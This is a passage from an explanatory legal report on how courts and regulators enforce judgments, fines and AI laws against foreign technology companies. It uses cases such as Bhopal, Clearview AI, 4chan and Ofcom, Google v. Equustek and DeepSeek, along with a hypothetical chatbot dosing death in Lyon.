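The criminal case took much longer. Prosecutors first charged the managers with culpable homicide, which required proof that the accused knew their conduct was likely to cause death. In 1996 India's Supreme Court reduced the charge against the Indian defendants to causing death by negligence. A court in Bhopal convicted seven of them and the Indian company in June 2010. It sentenced the men to two years in prison, the maximum, and released them on bail the same day.

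Anderson never returned for trial, and in 2002 the Bhopal court refused to reduce the charge against him. India asked for his extradition in 2003. The United States rejected the request in 2004, saying it did not meet the treaty's requirements. Anderson died in Florida in 2014.

Anderson's case illustrates how long an executive can stay out of reach. India waited almost two decades to formally request his extradition, and by then it was harder to connect decisions at the American headquarters with the leak. People sometimes cite the case as evidence that the United States won't extradite an executive for negligence, but it is weak evidence of that because the charge was more serious than negligence and the American government did not publicly explain which requirements India had failed to meet.

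### ThyssenKrupp

On the night of 5 December 2007, a fire broke out at a Turin steelworks owned by the German group ThyssenKrupp. Seven workers died. The company was planning to close the plant and had put off spending on fire safety there.

A court in Turin first convicted Harald Espenhahn, the head of the Italian subsidiary, of intentional homicide, based on conditional intent. Higher courts held that he had trusted nobody would die, and found him guilty only of negligence. In 2016 Italy's highest criminal court confirmed sentences of nine years and eight months for Espenhahn and six years and three months for Gerald Priegnitz, another German manager. It also confirmed the convictions of four Italian colleagues.

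Espenhahn and Priegnitz were in Germany by then. EU rules let one member state enforce a prison sentence imposed by another, and shorten the sentence if it exceeds the enforcing state's maximum for the crime. German courts accepted the Italian convictions and reduced both sentences to five years, the German maximum for negligent homicide. The two men began serving them in 2020, more than twelve years after the fire.

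Italy succeeded because Germany also punishes simple negligence and because EU law left German judges few reasons to refuse. If the company in the Lyon example were German, France could use the same rules against its managers. France has only the extradition treaty to use against managers in California.

### What a country can do without the other's help

A state has the most power over whatever a company keeps on its territory. French authorities could search X's offices in France and call its French employees as witnesses without asking the US government. But a local office that sells advertising may hold few records of how engineers abroad built a model, and the company can close it. In August 2024, X shut its office in Brazil, saying that a judge had threatened to arrest its legal representative. Brazil's Supreme Court then blocked the platform, and restored access in October after X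 appointed a new representative, obeyed the court's orders and paid its fines.

Executives also risk arrest when they travel. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, when he landed near Paris in August 2024, and judges placed him under formal investigation. If French judges issued an arrest warrant for the manager in the Lyon example, they could send it to every EU country, and he might have to avoid all of them.

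France can also try defendants who do not attend. The European Court of Human Rights allows this, but a convicted person must be able to get a new trial unless he knew about the first one and chose not to attend, or deliberately evaded justice. A United States federal court cannot begin a trial without the accused. A French conviction in his absence would put pressure on the manager, but he would not be imprisoned under it while he remained in California. American judges usually treat such a conviction as only an accusation, so France would still have to show probable cause to extradite him.

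Governments have also made it easier to demand data directly from technology companies. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is on a server abroad. The Act also lets the United States make agreements that allow foreign authorities to send orders straight to American providers. Britain and Australia have such agreements, while the EU opened talks on one in 2019 but does not appear to have concluded it. Foreign authorities can't use these orders to infringe freedom of speech. They also can't target Americans or people in the United States, so the agreements would be little use for investigating a manager in California.

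Under the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, a prosecutor or judge in one member state can order a provider's representative in another to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. The regulation covers American providers that serve people in the EU, wherever they store the data. To obtain the contents of messages, the authorities must usually be investigating a crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Involuntary homicide in France just meets that threshold.

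The regulation has two weaknesses in a case against an AI company. It covers communication services and services for which storing users' data is a defining feature, and it is unclear whether a chatbot that keeps old conversations qualifies. American law also generally forbids providers to give the contents of users' messages directly to a foreign government. A company that would break American law by obeying an order can object, and a court in the country that issued the order then decides whether it must comply.

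Both the CLOUD Act and the EU regulation mainly cover data that a provider holds for its users. If the regulation covers chatbots, a French judge could use it to find out whether the chatbot had given other people in France the wrong dose. She would still need mutual legal assistance to get the company's own test report.

### Does any treaty cover negligent harm by AI?

No treaty requires states to make negligent harm by an AI system a crime. The Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime covers offences such as breaking into computers and distributing child abuse images, but only when people commit them intentionally. The Council's 2024 convention on AI sets duties for governments but creates no crimes.

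The United Nations adopted its own cybercrime convention in December 2024. It gained more than 70 signatories, including the EU but not the United States, at a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. The convention takes effect 90 days after 40 states ratify it, and fewer than 40 appear to have done so.

The crimes on the convention's list also require intent, and they include sharing intimate images without consent. But the convention would help with some negligence cases too, because states must cooperate in collecting electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Negligent homicide in Germany, Italy and Japan would qualify, but involuntary homicide in France normally would not, because its maximum sentence is normally three years.

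## Can a foreign judgment or fine be collected from an AI company?

If the Lyon family won damages in a French court and the company refused to pay, French bailiffs could seize whatever it had in France, such as a bank account or money that French customers owed it. To reach anything in California, the family would have to ask a court there to recognise the French judgment, which means accepting it without retrying the case. They could then collect the money as if a Californian court had made the award.

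Governments usually can't collect fines through another country's courts. "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another," Chief Justice John Marshall wrote for the US Supreme Court in 1825, and most countries still follow that rule. EU states are an exception, because they have agreed to collect many of one another's criminal fines. If a French criminal court fined the Californian company and also awarded damages to the family, the family could probably collect the damages in California, but the French state could not collect the fine there.

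### How American courts treat foreign judgments

The United States has no general federal statute on recognising foreign judgments, so state law governs most cases. Most states have adopted one of two model statutes. California's version covers final judgments for money, except those for taxes, fines or other penalties. A judge must refuse recognition if the foreign country lacks impartial courts or if the foreign court had no jurisdiction over the defendant. The judge may also refuse if the winner obtained the judgment by fraud or if the judgment conflicts with California or US public policy.

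An award can look like a penalty and still be collectable. A French court ordered Alan Wofsy, an art publisher in San Francisco, to pay €2 million for reproducing photographs of Picasso's works in breach of an earlier order. In 2016 the federal appeals court that covers California held that this was not a fine, because the money was to go to the owner of the photographs rather than the French state.

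The public-policy exception is narrow, and a difference between the two countries' laws is not enough to trigger it. In 2013 the same appeals court enforced a Japanese award against a California church that had induced a woman to give away most of her assets. The church had argued that the award violated its religious freedom under the First Amendment.

American courts are more protective of speech. In 1995 a federal court in Washington, DC refused to enforce a British libel judgment because it conflicted with the First Amendment. Congress set a similar rule nationwide in the SPEECH Act of 2010, which allows an American court to enforce a foreign defamation judgment only if the foreign law protected speech at least as much as American law does, or if the defendant would have lost under American law.

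The act would have been a serious obstacle for the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely linked to a bribery scandal. In the United States, a public official suing over a false statement about his conduct must prove that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. That is hard to prove against a company if nobody there had read the chatbot's answer.

### Yahoo and the French order

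In 2000 the French anti-racism league LICRA and a French union of Jewish students sued the American company Yahoo in Paris because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia on its auction site. The judge ordered Yahoo to block French users from those auctions and threatened a penalty of 100,000 francs for each day it delayed. Experts had told him that Yahoo could identify about 70% of French users from their internet addresses.

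Yahoo then sued the two groups in California, asking for a declaration that no American court could enforce the order. A federal judge agreed in 2001, relying on the First Amendment. But in 2006 an appeals court dismissed Yahoo's case by six votes to five. Three of the six judges thought the court had no jurisdiction over the French groups. The other three thought it was too early to decide, because the groups had not tried to collect any money and Yahoo had since banned most of the items from its auctions.

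The Yahoo case suggests that an American company may have to wait until someone tries to collect before it can challenge a foreign order in a US court. People sometimes cite the case as proof that the First Amendment defeats foreign orders, but the only ruling to that effect did not survive the appeal. Yahoo had changed its auction rules long before the appeal ended, so the French groups largely got what they wanted without collecting anything.

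### The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention

The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 could make recognition more predictable, because it requires member countries to recognise one another's judgments in many civil cases. It is in force for the EU states except Denmark, and for the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Uruguay and a few others. The United States signed it in 2022 but does not appear to have ratified it, and China does not appear to have joined. The convention therefore doesn't yet cover the home countries of most large AI developers.

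It also excludes several kinds of claim that people are likely to bring over AI, including defamation, privacy and most intellectual property disputes. It does not cover regulators' fines. Courts may refuse to enforce punitive damages. In 1992, Germany's Federal Court of Justice enforced the compensation in a Californian judgment but not the $400,000 in punitive damages.

Even if the United States ratified the convention, it might not help in the Lyon case. A judgment over a death qualifies if the act that directly caused the death took place in the country where the court sits. The company would say that it acted in California, where it built and released the model. The family would answer that the direct cause was the wrong dose, which the chatbot gave in Lyon. The family wouldn't need to win this argument if the company had defended the French case without contesting jurisdiction, or if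 the claim arose from the work of a French branch. They could also rely on California's statute, since the convention allows countries to enforce judgments that don't qualify under it.

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, has collected billions of photographs from websites and social media. Police forces and other customers use its software to search those photographs for a person's face. PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* puts Clearview's total European fines at about €100 million.

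| Country | Fine | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million (2022) | No reported payment |
| Greece | €20 million (2022) | No reported payment |
| France | €20 million (2022), plus €5.2 million for not complying (2023) | No reported payment |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million (2024) | No reported payment |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million (2022) | Under appeal |

When the Dutch authority announced its fine, Clearview called the decision "unenforceable" and said it had no office or customers in the EU. The privacy group noyb also says Clearview has no EU establishment and has not paid its fines, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

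Clearview did contest the British case. In 2023 a tribunal held that the UK's Information Commissioner had no power to fine the company. The commissioner won most of his appeal to the Upper Tribunal in October 2025, and that December the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026.

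*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the three points in dispute. The first is whether Clearview itself monitors the behaviour of people in Britain, which would bring a foreign company under UK data protection law. The second is whether the law covers its work because that work relates to monitoring by its customers. The third is whether, if the work does relate to such monitoring, Clearview still escapes the law because those customers are foreign governments. No judgment appears to have been published by early December.

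Clearview argues that, in addition to the fine, an order to delete the data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). But if it lost and still refused to obey, British officials would face the same difficulty as the other European authorities, because its business is in the United States.

Canadian judges have also held that local privacy law applies to Clearview. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to stop collecting images of people in the province without their consent and to delete those it had. In February 2026, after Clearview had left the Canadian market, the province's Court of Appeal upheld the order. It found that the company's online activities had a real and substantial connection with the province, as Torkin's *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy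 Commissioner)* explains. On 20 April Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear an appeal, but the court's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026) listed no decision as of early June.

On 28 October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers under section 63 of the country's Data Protection Act. The group hopes the risk of prison will matter more to executives than a fine on the company, particularly if they travel to Europe. A complaint only asks prosecutors to investigate, and no charges appear to have followed.

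Prosecutors would have to prove that the managers meant to make an unlawful profit or to harm someone. The maximum sentence is one year, which is just long enough for a European arrest warrant but probably too short for extradition from the United States.

Clearview has taken American courts more seriously. In March 2025 a federal judge in Illinois approved a settlement that gave people whose face images Clearview had collected a 23% stake in the company. Lawyers valued the stake at about $52 million. Clearview could not put its assets out of that court's reach by leaving a foreign market.

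### 4chan and Ofcom

Some American websites have sued a foreign regulator as well as ignoring its fines. Britain's Online Safety Act requires websites with British users to assess the risk of illegal content and keep children away from pornography. Ofcom, the British regulator, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for not answering its questions. In March 2026 Ofcom fined the site another £520,000, mostly for not checking users' ages.

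4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington, DC in August 2025, arguing that its demands violated their constitutional rights. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. American law generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from lawsuits, and he found that Ofcom had acted as a regulator, not a business. He wrote that the forums were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*).

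The judge did not decide whether Ofcom could collect its fines in the United States, but he suggested it would have trouble. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes his remarks that American courts generally reject foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and need not enforce penal judgments whether or not they violate it. The rule on penal judgments matters more for AI companies, because it would apply even to a fine for careless testing that had nothing to do with speech.

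Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, and his title overstates what happened. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee on 20 October that if foreign courts stood in the way, at some point "we won't be able to recover that money". Companies had paid only two of the eleven fines Ofcom had issued under the act since March 2025, according to a report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Of the sites that had not paid, four had blocked British users and three had changed nothing.

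Ofcom replies to its critics that a service used in Britain must follow British law, wherever the company is based. 4chan has about 1.4 million monthly visitors there, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void*. A site that blocks British users may not pay its fine, but it no longer exposes them to the risks that concern Ofcom. Ofcom can also ask a British court to make payment companies and advertisers stop dealing with a site, or to make internet providers block it. These orders don't need an American judge's approval, although users can get around a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises their location.

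Most companies seem to cooperate before anyone has to enforce a judgment or fine against them. Ofcom had sent 197 demands for information to businesses with US addresses by April 2026, and almost all recipients complied, according to the Office of Rep. Warren Davidson (2026). Davidson, a Republican congressman, considers their compliance evidence of intimidation. Companies may be less willing to pay a large fine, which costs much more than answering questions.

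Two Republican bills, Davidson's HOMEFRONT Act and the GRANITE Act, would bar American courts from enforcing foreign "censorship" laws that conflict with the First Amendment and would let Americans sue the foreign authorities. Under the GRANITE Act, they could obtain only a declaration that the foreign order was unenforceable, not damages. R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026) supports that limit on the grounds that the chance of winning large sums would encourage opportunistic lawsuits. A similar Wyoming bill, which would have allowed damages of at least $1 million for each violation, passed one chamber of the state legislature and stalled in the other.

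The HOMEFRONT Act would also bar American officials from helping foreign investigations under such laws. The Justice Department reportedly refused to give such help over X and Grok. Neither federal bill appears to have become law by early December 2026.

### Why some companies pay

These bills would do little to protect a company with a large business abroad. *GRANITE ACT* (Alexandersson, 2026) points out that most large social media companies have European subsidiaries, often in Ireland, and that EU authorities could still enforce decisions against those subsidiaries and their assets. The same is true of an AI company with an office in Dublin, staff in Paris and subscribers across the EU. It could refuse to pay only by giving up property and customers that are probably worth more than the fine.

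Such a company usually contests a penalty in the local courts instead. When Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, the company appealed in Italy. In 2023, it had changed how it handled Italians' data within a month of the authority's order to stop processing it.

Local assets are less useful to a claimant if they belong to a different company in the same group. In 2011 a court in Ecuador ordered the American oil company Chevron to pay billions of dollars over pollution in the Amazon. Chevron had almost no assets in Ecuador, and a New York judge later barred the claimants from profiting from the judgment because he found that their side had obtained it by fraud. The claimants also tried to collect from Chevron's Canadian subsidiary, but Ontario's Court of Appeal held in 2018 that the subsidiary was a separate company and did not owe the debt.

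Courts in other countries may give less weight to that separation. In 2024 a Brazilian Supreme Court judge took about $3 million from the Brazilian accounts of X and the satellite company Starlink to pay fines that X owed. Elon Musk controlled both companies, but they were separate businesses.

A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download may have no foreign accounts, staff or paying customers, even if thousands of people abroad use the model. It can ignore a foreign fine with few immediate consequences, as Clearview has. Its managers may still have to avoid travelling to the country that imposed the fine, and the company would be taking a risk if it later opened an office or accepted customers there.

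### What a French award would be worth in California

Suppose a French criminal court convicted the company over the death in Lyon and fined it the maximum of €225,000. Suppose it also awarded the man's widow and two children €30,000 each for grief and €400,000 between them for lost financial support. If the company had no assets in Europe, France would probably never collect the fine. The family could expect a Californian court to recognise most or all of their €490,000 award, because that part of the judgment compensates private people.

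The company's best objection would probably be that the French court had no jurisdiction over it. A Californian judge would be unlikely to accept Article 14 of the French Civil Code alone, since it depends only on the claimant's nationality. The family would have a stronger case if it proved that the company had offered its chatbot to people in France and that the man had died there after using it. The case would be stronger still if the company had defended the French suit on its merits. If the company had never appeared in the French court, it could raise the objection for the first time in California.

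A Californian judge may also refuse to recognise a judgment if the parties had agreed to settle the dispute elsewhere. But a forum clause in the company's terms of service should not affect the €490,000, because that money compensates the relatives for their own losses.

Objections based on the substance of French law would be weaker. California already makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, so a French award without proof of negligence would hardly offend its public policy. The company could still argue that the award punished speech, but the church case suggests that a constitutional argument does not always defeat a foreign award. The GRANITE Act could strengthen the company's position if it became law, because it would cover any foreign law with the "substantial effect" of penalising expression. The family would answer that the French law concerns dangerous products.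 Much would depend on whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech, which is unsettled.

If the judge recognised the award, it would usually earn 10% interest a year in California, so the company would have little reason to delay payment. But recognition would not let the family seek the larger award that a Californian jury might have made.

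## Can one model obey many countries' laws at once?

A company that obeyed every country's rules from the start would face fewer foreign judgments and fines. But a growing number of AI laws cover models built abroad, and these laws differ. A company that hosts its model can usually comply with all of them, either by following the strictest rule everywhere or by treating users in each country differently. Compliance is harder if one country requires what another forbids, or if a court orders a worldwide change.

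### The reach of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (*Article 2*). The company in the Lyon example offers its chatbot to people in France, so the Act covers it.

The Act also applies to foreign developers and deployers if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". This rule can cover a company that has no European customers for its software. If a recruitment firm in India uses its AI system to rank job applications for a French employer, the Act applies to the firm because the employer uses the ranking in France.

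Read literally, the rule would also cover a developer in Texas whose user emails a chatbot's answer to a friend in Lyon. The Act's preamble suggests a narrower reading, in which the rule applies only if the developer intended people to use the output in the EU. This is probably the better reading, because otherwise no developer could tell in advance whether the Act applied to it.

The rules take effect in stages, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

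| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants |
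| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The December 2026 ban and the last two dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed the high-risk rules partly because technical standards were late. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules would have applied, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

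National authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but each authority can use them only once its government has set it up, according to Data Protection Report (2026). The European Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models itself and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A general chatbot does not become high-risk under the AI Act just because somebody asks it about a medicine. If the company had marketed it for calculating doses, it might count as a medical device, but the Act's rules for such devices do not apply until August 2028.

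### South Korea's local representatives

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. A foreign company can fall under it without an office or a server in the country, explains 이 (2026), a Korean lawyer, in a column on the role of local representatives. A company with no address or office in Korea must appoint such a representative if it meets any one of these conditions:

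- It had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year.
- Its AI services earned at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year.
- It had an average of at least one million Korean users a day in the last three months of that year.
- The authorities have already fined it for disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation.

The representative submits the results of safety measures for the most advanced systems, asks the government whether a system counts as "high-impact", and helps keep the safety documents for high-impact systems accurate. If the representative breaks the law in doing this work, the law treats the breach as the company's own.

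Requiring foreign companies to appoint a representative gives Korean officials someone to contact, which European regulators have lacked with Clearview, but it doesn't give them assets to seize. The fine for failing to appoint one is 20 million won, only about $13,000. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, reports that Korea is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year. In August 2026, ZDNet Korea reported that Anthropic was the only foreign company to have registered a representative under the act.

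Other Korean laws have their own requirements. OpenAI has a representative under privacy law, according to Digital Today. *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company must also have one under consumer law by 21 January 2027. One service can therefore have several sets of duties within a single country.

### Copyright and the place of training

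Whether the European and Korean acts apply depends mainly on where people use a model or feel its effects. Whether copyright law applies usually depends on where somebody copied the work, so in *Clare v. Meta*, Canada's Federal Court struck out the authors' claim over Llama, a family of models Meta had trained in the United States.

Canadian courts normally strike out a claim only if it has no reasonable chance of success even if the claimant's version of the facts is true. The authors therefore lost without a trial about what Meta had done. Entangled Text reports that similar suits continue in British Columbia and Quebec, whose courts do not have to follow the Federal Court. The news publishers' case against OpenAI in Ontario also continues.

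Canadian authors can still sue in the United States under American copyright law, but they would probably face a fair use defence. A federal judge in San Francisco accepted that defence in another case over Llama in 2025, largely because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books.

The photo agency Getty Images met the same obstacle in England. It alleged that Stability AI had copied millions of its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, but dropped that claim during the 2025 trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Getty then argued that the finished model was an illegal copy that Stability had imported into Britain. The High Court rejected this argument in November 2025 because the model did not store the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over images that reproduced its watermarks,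 and received permission to appeal the copyright ruling.

A week later a Munich court held that a model that could repeat song lyrics did contain copies of them. The disagreement matters beyond music because, if a model contains copies of works it was trained on, bringing it into a country might infringe copyright there even if the training was legal where it happened.

The usual rule lets a developer train in a country with weak copyright protection and then sell the model elsewhere. Some scholars think the AI Act closes this gap. Article 53 requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and the preamble says this should apply wherever the training took place. These scholars argue that the duty would be pointless unless the developer also had to comply with that law.

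Poesen, in *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI*, disagrees. He accepts that the preamble gives the argument some support, but says a duty to have a policy does not change where EU copyright law applies. The Act's general exemption for development work before a model reaches the market also supports his reading. Under his reading, the Commission could fine a developer that had no policy, but a French novelist could not claim damages under French law for copying in California.

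Poesen also considers applying the law of the country where the developer lives or where the server held the copied work. Either side could exploit such rules by relocating itself or its files. He suggests looking instead at where the infringement has effects, or letting courts weigh several connections. An effects rule would suit hosted models better, because the company knows where it sells them, but it could expose one act of copying to the law of every country where the model is sold.

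### Four ways to comply

A developer can follow the strictest rule everywhere. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, Microsoft gave consumers worldwide the main rights it created, such as the right to see and delete their data. A single system is simpler to run, and people outside the EU benefited. The approach works less well for speech, because a chatbot that avoided saying anything illegal in any country could not discuss religion, monarchy or war properly with anybody.

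A company can also vary its service by location. After the scandal over Grok's sexualised images, X announced in January 2026 that it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in countries where this was illegal. It also said that Grok's account on X would stop editing photographs of real people in this way for all users. A company that varies its service by location must track many laws and maintain different filters for each group of countries, and people in countries with weaker laws get less protection.

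Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection authority had asked for more information about privacy. Delaying a launch gives a company time to meet a regulator's demands, but competitors can win customers in the meantime.

The last option is to leave the country. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 while it dealt with the data protection authority's order. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools to bypass blocks rose. Leaving also doesn't resolve claims for harm that has already happened.

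Sometimes the developer's own government decides whether foreign customers can use a model. Nam (2026) reports in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* that the United States placed an export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in June 2026, and that Ha Jung-woo, a senior Korean official, warned in August that such controls could return at any time. A foreign customer could lose access to a model that is legal in the customer's country.

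### What location filters can and cannot do

A hosting company can estimate a user's country from her internet address and check it against her phone number, bank card or, if she allows it, her phone's location. It can then run the same model everywhere but, for each country, add different instructions or a second program that checks the answers. The company in the Lyon example could block dosage questions from users in France without retraining the model.

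These checks stop most ordinary users, but anyone can disguise their internet address with a VPN. Combining several checks makes evasion harder, but it requires the company to collect more personal data, which privacy law may restrict. Travellers cause a different problem. A woman from Lyon on holiday in Toronto may have a French account and a Canadian internet address, so the company has to decide which country's rules to apply. France and Canada may each expect it to apply their own.

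Filters work less well when users reach the model through another business. If a Spanish firm builds a health app on an American model, the model's developer may see only requests from the firm's server, which could be in Ireland. The developer can require the firm by contract to block users in certain countries, but it has to rely on the firm to do so.

A filter also goes by the user's location, and the person at risk may be in another country. Someone in a country without a law against sexual deepfakes can upload a photograph of a woman in Lyon, and the filter will apply only the rules of the user's country. Rules that protect third parties are therefore much safer when applied everywhere.

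Courts should not expect a perfect filter. A company that uses several reasonable checks and responds when it learns that users are evading them has a good argument that it did not aim its service at the blocked country. That argument is weak if the company only asks users to tick a box saying they live elsewhere, particularly if it keeps accepting bank cards from the blocked country.

### When two duties conflict

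Two laws conflict only if a company cannot obey both. If France requires a warning about medicines and California does not, the company can show the warning to everybody. In many supposed conflicts, one law requires something that the other leaves optional.

Privacy laws usually allow companies to report dangerous users in an emergency, although people often cite such reports as a real conflict between laws because they disclose private conversations to the police. Canada's federal privacy statute lets a company disclose information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. The GDPR allows disclosure to protect somebody's vital interests. If OpenAI had believed that the future Tumbler Ridge killer was about to attack, neither law would normally have prevented a warning.

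The emergency exception in the US Stored Communications Act covers disclosure only to American authorities. If the Act applies to chatbots, a US company that wants to warn police in Canada may be safer giving the conversations to the FBI, which can pass the warning on.

The conflict arises when the suspicion is weak. If Canada required AI companies to report every user who described a violent fantasy, a company could not rely on that duty to report a user in Munich, because under the GDPR only an EU or member state law counts as a legal obligation that justifies handling someone's data. The company would need another justification and would have to show that the disclosure was necessary. It could report weak suspicions only for users in Canada, but that would not help with a user in Munich who talked vaguely about attacking a school in Toronto. A legislature that creates such a duty should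 limit it to serious and specific threats, which would remove most conflicts and spare the police many false alarms.

OpenAI faced a sharper conflict in the *New York Times*'s copyright suit. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered it to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those it would have deleted because of privacy laws. The GDPR gives Europeans a right to have their data erased, with an exception for data needed in legal claims. It is uncertain whether that exception covers millions of conversations that might be relevant to an American lawsuit. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

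Courts can reduce conflicts like this by narrowing their orders. The New York court could have asked for a sample of conversations from the start, or excluded users in countries with a right to erasure unless the newspaper showed that it needed their data.

### Court orders that apply worldwide

Judges have argued for years about whether one country can decide what people see everywhere. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), a small technology company in British Columbia accused a distributor of selling copies of its products online. The distributor ignored court orders and left the province, so a judge ordered Google to remove the distributor's websites from search results worldwide. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order by seven votes to two, because hiding the sites only in Canada would have let buyers elsewhere keep finding them.

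Google then persuaded a federal judge in California that the order was unenforceable in the United States. The Canadian court refused Google's request to change the order, because the American ruling did not show that obeying it would break American law. A company that wants relief from a worldwide order may therefore have to prove that obeying it would break another country's law, not just that the two countries' laws differ.

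The EU's Court of Justice was more cautious in *Google v. CNIL* (2019). The French data protection authority had fined Google €100,000 for removing certain results about individuals from its European sites only. The court held that EU law required Google to remove the results across the EU and discourage Europeans from finding them on its other sites, but did not require worldwide removal. It left open whether a national authority could order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against free expression.

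In April 2024 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, ordered X to remove videos of a bishop being stabbed in a Sydney church. X hid them from users in Australia, but the commissioner argued that this was not enough because Australians with a VPN could still watch them. In May a federal judge refused to extend a temporary order for worldwide removal, because the order would in effect have let an Australian official decide what people everywhere could see. The commissioner dropped the case the next month.

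These cases conflict less than they seem to. The Canadian judges doubted that any country would object to hiding websites that sold copied equipment, while other countries might well allow people to watch a newsworthy video. By that reasoning, a French judge has a good case for ordering the company to correct a deadly dosing error everywhere, because no country wants its citizens to take a fatal dose. The judge should hesitate, though, before ordering the company to make its model give users worldwide a single account of a disputed historical event.

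Adapting to each country's laws is harder for a language model than for a search engine, which can keep a page in its index and hide it in one country. A model stores what it has learned across its weights, the billions of numbers that produce its answers, so there is no separate entry for each fact that engineers could hide. A company normally runs copies of the same weights in every country, so if a court orders it to retrain the model to remove a fact, people everywhere get the changed model. The company could keep a separate version for one country, but it would have to test and update both versions. Retraining can also damage unrelated abilities.

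Regulators have already ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photographs, after alleging that it had misled those users. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, said in December 2024 that authorities could order the deletion of a model whose developer had used personal data illegally. Such an order can be fair to the people whose data the company used, but it takes the model away from customers in countries whose authorities had no complaint.

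A judge who only wants to protect people in her own country should usually start by ordering a local filter. She has better reason to order a change to the model's weights if users can easily get around the filter, or if the model itself contains material the company had no right to keep.

### Models that nobody can recall

All these options assume the company still controls the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer can publish a safer version later but can't make people install it.

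Italy's action against the Chinese company DeepSeek shows the difference. On 30 January 2025, the Italian data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company said it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores.

The order concerned the personal data that DeepSeek collected through its own service. It did not affect R1, the model DeepSeek had published ten days earlier under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. An Italian could still download R1 and run it without sending any data to China, or use it through another company such as Microsoft, which had begun offering it on its cloud service the day before the order. This was a sensible result for a complaint about where users' data went, but the order would have been little use if the complaint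 had been that R1 gave people dangerous advice.

The same limit applied when Italy's competition authority closed a separate case in January 2026, after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its chatbot could generate false information. DeepSeek can add those warnings to its own app, but not to a copy of the model that an office in Milan runs on its own computers.

A developer can try to restrict an open-weight model by contract. Meta's 2024 licence for the Llama 3.2 models that could interpret images gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, although Europeans could use products that other firms built with the models. Such a term may let Meta sue a European company that ignores it, but it can't prevent the company from running a copy it has downloaded.

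Regulators can still act against the businesses that make open models easy to use, such as app stores, cloud companies and firms that build products on the models. If a pharmacy chain in Lyon ran an open model as its own chatbot, a French court could act against the chain whether or not it could also act against the developer. If a person ran the model privately at home, the authorities would have nobody but that person to regulate.

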